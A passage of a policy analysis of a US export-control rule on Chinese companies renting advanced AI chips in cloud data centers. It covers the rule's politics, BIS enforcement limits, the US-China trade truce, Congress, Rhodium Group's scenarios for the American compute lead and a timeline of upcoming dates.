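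The rule's wording reflects a dispute inside the administration. Stuttaford (2026), in *Nvidia*, cites a New York Times report that officials had disagreed considerably about remote access and that the Commerce Department leaned toward leniency. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also complained publicly that Commerce was late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed. On the day the rule came out, President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Trump added, "I understand both sides of it," according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

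The Commerce Department, which seems to have wanted the rule less than Treasury did, now has to run it. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) receives the license applications, and the Defense, Energy and State Departments normally review them too. Treasury has no regular vote. Treasury Secretary Bessent can still press for refusals, as he did over Megaspeed, but only if he hears about the application.

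Bessent also leads the trade talks with China. After meeting Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in September, he said they had discussed whether they could do "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things" (*US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). So he has more reason than anyone else in the cabinet to defend the rule, but he would also be the one to offer it to Beijing as a concession.

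The timing raises doubts too. BIS issued the rule a week after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, when few people in Washington wanted to be seen defending chip sales to China. By 4 December Huang had his job back. Nanos and colleagues nevertheless think the old policy won't return, because both Congress and the companies that finance and build data centers have become warier of China.

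### How BIS could loosen or tighten it

An interim final rule is fully in force, and BIS can leave it that way for years. The comment period ends on 19 January, but BIS has no deadline for issuing a final version. It can also change or suspend the rule almost immediately, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the usual duty to give notice and hear comments first.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has just done this with the "affiliates rule", which extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. That was also an interim final rule, and BIS suspended it after six weeks as part of a truce with Beijing. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but that day BIS published *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), which extended it to 10 January 2027. The notice also shows that BIS had yet to consider the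 public comments on the original rule.

Other recent controls on China have had mixed fates:

| Control | What happened to it | Time until it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption of denial for chips like the H200, from October 2022 | BIS replaced it with case-by-case review | About three years |
| Headquarters test, from November 2023 | BIS confirmed it in May 2026 and applied it to renters in November | Still in force |
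| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | BIS said it would not enforce it, then rescinded it 18 months later | Four months |
| Restriction on H20 sales, April 2025 | Washington agreed to license the sales | Three months |
| Affiliates rule, September 2025 | BIS suspended it | Six weeks |

New controls have a poor record. Of the two that the Trump administration introduced in 2025, one lasted three months and the other, the affiliates rule, lasted six weeks. In both cases, China was restricting exports of minerals that American manufacturers needed. The older controls lasted longer, and the November rule builds on one of them, the headquarters test. But the November rule will be only six weeks old at the end of December, so it is too early to say it has outlasted the affiliates rule.

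Officials who wanted to loosen the rule would probably do it through licenses, as with the H20, because they could approve one customer at a time without having to publish anything. They could also leave the rule in place and not enforce it, as BIS did with the AI Diffusion Rule for a year and a half. Industry comments are more likely to lead to a higher threshold, which would matter little because a frontier run is hundreds of times larger than the current threshold.

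BIS could tighten the rule just as easily. It could announce a presumption of denial for large training runs, or specify that a hyperscaler must learn who its resellers' customers are. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five that now need licenses for all advanced chips. None of these changes would cover data centers in the United States, which BIS probably needs a new law to regulate.

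A lawsuit is less likely to end the rule. Few cloud companies will want to sue BIS, which approves their chips, and the exemption that lets it skip public comment also shields it from most of the usual grounds for challenging a regulation. A company could still argue that BIS had gone beyond the act, which covers exports, reexports and transfers. That argument would be strongest against the deadline for existing rentals, which may involve none of these. A company that BIS penalized for a past deployment could also dispute the claims that Morrison Foerster calls "contestable". In either case, the requirement for new rentals would probably survive.

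### Whether BIS can catch violations

BIS is small for the job. Its budget in fiscal 2024 was about $190 million, less than a sixth of what Tencent agreed to pay for chips in Japan. Congress has since raised it, but the money has to cover export controls on everything from machine tools to goods bound for Russia. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security reported that BIS had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* concludes that enforcers can't effectively track AI chips at scale.

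BIS can impose large penalties, but they come late. In April 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling about $1.1 billion of drives to Huawei without licenses. The last shipment had left 19 months earlier. In July 2025 Cadence, which makes software for designing chips, agreed to pay about $140 million to BIS and the Justice Department over sales to a Chinese military university that had ended in 2021.

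Megaspeed is the most relevant case because it rents out chips. The first three dates below come from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments that ABC News reported on 16 November, and the last comes from Rhodium Group:

- 2024: Commerce opens an investigation.
- May 2025: Commerce asks Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed.
- June 2025: Commerce agents and Singapore police inspect Megaspeed's sites, and Nvidia stops selling to the company.
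- 23 November 2026: Commerce puts Megaspeed on the Entity List.

Seventeen months passed between the inspection and the listing, long enough for five consecutive 100-day training runs. The delay did less harm than it might have because Nvidia had already stopped supplying new chips, but no event in the timeline would have stopped Megaspeed's customers from using the chips it already had.

BIS has faster tools. It can impose a license requirement on a company immediately by letter, as it did with Nvidia's H20. It can also issue a temporary denial order, a renewable order that cuts a company off from American goods for up to 180 days. BIS can do this before it finishes an investigation, but it needs evidence that a violation is imminent.

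BIS's small size matters less when it is policing the largest American cloud companies. Only a handful of them could host a run on 120,000 B200s, and their lawyers would answer a letter from BIS the same day. A few officials could keep track of the largest clusters at all of these companies. If a Chinese company trained openly at frontier scale in a hyperscaler's data center in Malaysia, BIS would most likely have approved it or decided not to look. In either case, a bigger budget would not have helped.

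Foreign clouds are harder to police than American ones because there are many more of them and BIS needs other governments' help to inspect them. Singapore has helped by joining the inspection and investigating whether Megaspeed made false declarations about servers bound for Malaysia. BIS has threatened to penalize countries that tolerate evasion, but penalizing Malaysia or Japan would start a dispute with a friendly government, and in Malaysia it could also disrupt American companies' own data centers. The threat of penalties is most believable against small operators, which BIS can add to the Entity List one by one.

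### What Beijing can offer or take away

The truce with China began in Busan, South Korea, in autumn 2025. Washington suspended the affiliates rule, and in return Beijing suspended its new worldwide controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. Beijing also agreed to issue general licenses for exporting rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users, according to Squire Patton Boggs. The firm advised clients in 2025 to treat the affiliates rule as a bargaining tool that BIS could bring back at short notice.

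Both sides have since extended the truce to 10 January 2027. Until then, China is suspending an additional 24 percent tariff on American goods, special port fees for ships linked to the United States, and measures against 27 American companies, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026), a Reuters report. It is also keeping its waivers for exports of certain critical minerals. International Business Times' *China Gives US Chipmakers Two-Month Lifeline* (2026) adds that China is still holding off on stricter checks of who uses its graphite.

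BIS issued the November rule outside this exchange, a week after China extended its side of the truce and on the day Trump left for Asia. China's Commerce Ministry warned of unspecified countermeasures the next day, and a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said China would "do what is necessary", according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

Yet Xi Jinping went ahead with his meeting with Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. He met Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader. The two talked for an hour but did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump told Xi that with the two of them in charge, "we are never going to have a problem."

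Beijing may be holding back because it cares less about the rule than its ministries suggest. Perhaps it wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips anyway. Alternatively, it may be waiting until January to respond, when it can let the mineral waivers lapse without openly breaking a promise. The second explanation seems more worrying for the rule's supporters, because American chipmakers need gallium and germanium, and in 2025 Washington gave up the affiliates rule within weeks when rare earth supplies were at stake.

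Trump has reasons to want a deal. The two governments have proposed $60 billion of reciprocal tariff cuts, including on about $17 billion of American farm goods, but haven't finished negotiating them. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade was easier to settle than chips and would help Trump in agricultural states after the midterms. If Chen is right, the leaders may keep putting off the argument about chips, which would leave the rule in place. Washington could also offer a smaller concession first by extending the suspension of the affiliates rule, since it would give up nothing it has today.

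### The new Congress and the 2028 election

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November and take control on 3 January. They are unlikely to defend Chinese companies' access to American chips. Rhodium Group notes that Democratic leaders presented the result as a rebuke of corruption around the president and of the technology lobby, and they could cite quiet licenses for Chinese customers of large American cloud companies as an example of both. Once they chair the committees, Democrats can subpoena the Commerce Department's records and question its officials under oath.

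Republicans who favor strict controls would also object if Trump weakened the rule. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule as a sign that America is "serious about closing dangerous export control loopholes" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)).

Congress can embarrass BIS more easily than it can force it to act. A law requiring BIS to refuse licenses would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act with 94 percent of the votes cast, so it would probably override a veto, but the full Senate has never voted on the bill. Another pending bill would let Congress review licenses to sell advanced chips to China, but it might not cover a license for chips in Malaysia that a Chinese company only rents. Congress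 has more freedom to act through BIS's budget, which it sets every year. It could pay for more officers in Southeast Asia, or withhold funds until BIS reports how many remote-access licenses it has granted.

Trump's administration will handle every license application in the period, because the next president takes office on 20 January 2029, three weeks after even the later deadline. The campaign for the 7 November 2028 election could still influence its decisions, since the Republican candidate may not want to defend a decision to allow a Chinese model onto American chips. But Trump will not face the voters again, and he may want a large agreement with Xi before he leaves office.

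### Rhodium Group's two scenarios

Rhodium Group has tried to measure how each course would affect the American lead. It divides the computing power installed in the United States by the computing power that Chinese companies can use in any country.

In the first scenario, Trump makes a deal and steers Chinese renting to American hyperscalers. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the controls on remote access and smuggling and take back the H200 licenses. Both scenarios assume that Washington closes the routes it doesn't control, smuggling and unregulated renting. The results for 2030 depend on how fast China expands its own chip production:

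| | Lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Lead in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Without strict enforcement, the lead in 2027 would be about sixfold. The deal raises that lead slightly at first, presumably because smuggling ends before the new rentals grow.

For every 100 units of computing power in the United States in 2030, Chinese companies would have 20 under the deal, or 33 if they succeed in expanding their own chip production. Under strict enforcement, they would have 6 or 20. If the American total is similar in both scenarios, the deal adds 13 or 14 units, and so does the expansion. Hawks can conclude that renting computing power matters as much as domestic chip production. Doves can point out that if Chinese production grows fast, the American lead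 in 2030 would be smaller even with strict enforcement than it would have been in 2027 without strict enforcement.

In the case of the deal, the ratio may count some chips on both sides, because a chip in Virginia that ByteDance rents is both installed in the United States and available to a Chinese company. American developers' real lead would then be smaller than 5 or 3 times.

The deal would mean no block on American clouds, because Washington would be sending Chinese developers to the companies a block is supposed to close to them, and licensed training counts as a failure of the block. It would also concentrate Chinese demand. By rough estimates, Chinese companies rent about 460,000 Blackwell-class chips at home and abroad, in American and foreign clouds, split among many providers. If most of that moved to three or four hyperscalers, a single large customer could more easily assemble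 the 260,000 or so chips that a frontier run may need at the start of 2028. The supervised renting that doves favor could include a limit on cluster size, which would preserve the block in the strict sense. But Beijing would have little reason to accept a deal that kept its companies away from the frontier.

BIS could carry out most of the deal without changing its rules. Renting in the United States is already lawful, and in Southeast Asia BIS could approve American companies' Chinese customers while refusing everyone else's. Strict enforcement would take much more work, because Congress would have to extend BIS's authority to American soil, and BIS would need more staff and would have to withdraw licenses that Nvidia and its customers have based their plans on.

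Rhodium Group expects an inconsistent policy between the two, because Washington fears retaliation and the influence of Trump's technology advisers rises and falls. That would probably mean few licenses abroad, slow enforcement against foreign clouds and no new rule for data centers in the United States.

### Dates to watch

BIS keeps license applications confidential, so the largest license decisions will have no public date. The events below are the best chances to learn about them.

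| Date | Event | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2026 | Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami | Any mention of cloud access or chip licenses |
| 17 December 2026 | Lutnick appears before the Senate Banking Committee | Whether Commerce wants authority over American data centers |
| December 2026 | Congress votes on the defense bill | Whether the final text covers remote access |
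| 3 January 2027 | The new Congress begins | Unpassed bills lapse, and Democrats can issue subpoenas |
| 10 January 2027 | The truce, China's mineral waivers and the suspension of the affiliates rule all expire | Whether an extension includes a change to the November rule |
| 19 January 2027 | Comments on the November rule close | Requests for a higher threshold or wider exemptions |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centers abroad need licenses for existing Chinese customers | Approvals, cutoffs, or operators that carry on regardless |
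| 1 October 2027 | The government's 2028 fiscal year begins | More money and overseas officers for BIS |
| 1 January 2028 | Earlier reading of "by 2028" | Whether a Chinese company is training at frontier scale on an American cloud |
| 7 November 2028 | Presidential election | Promises to keep or drop the controls |
| 31 December 2028 | Later reading of "by 2028" | The same test, with a much larger run as the standard |
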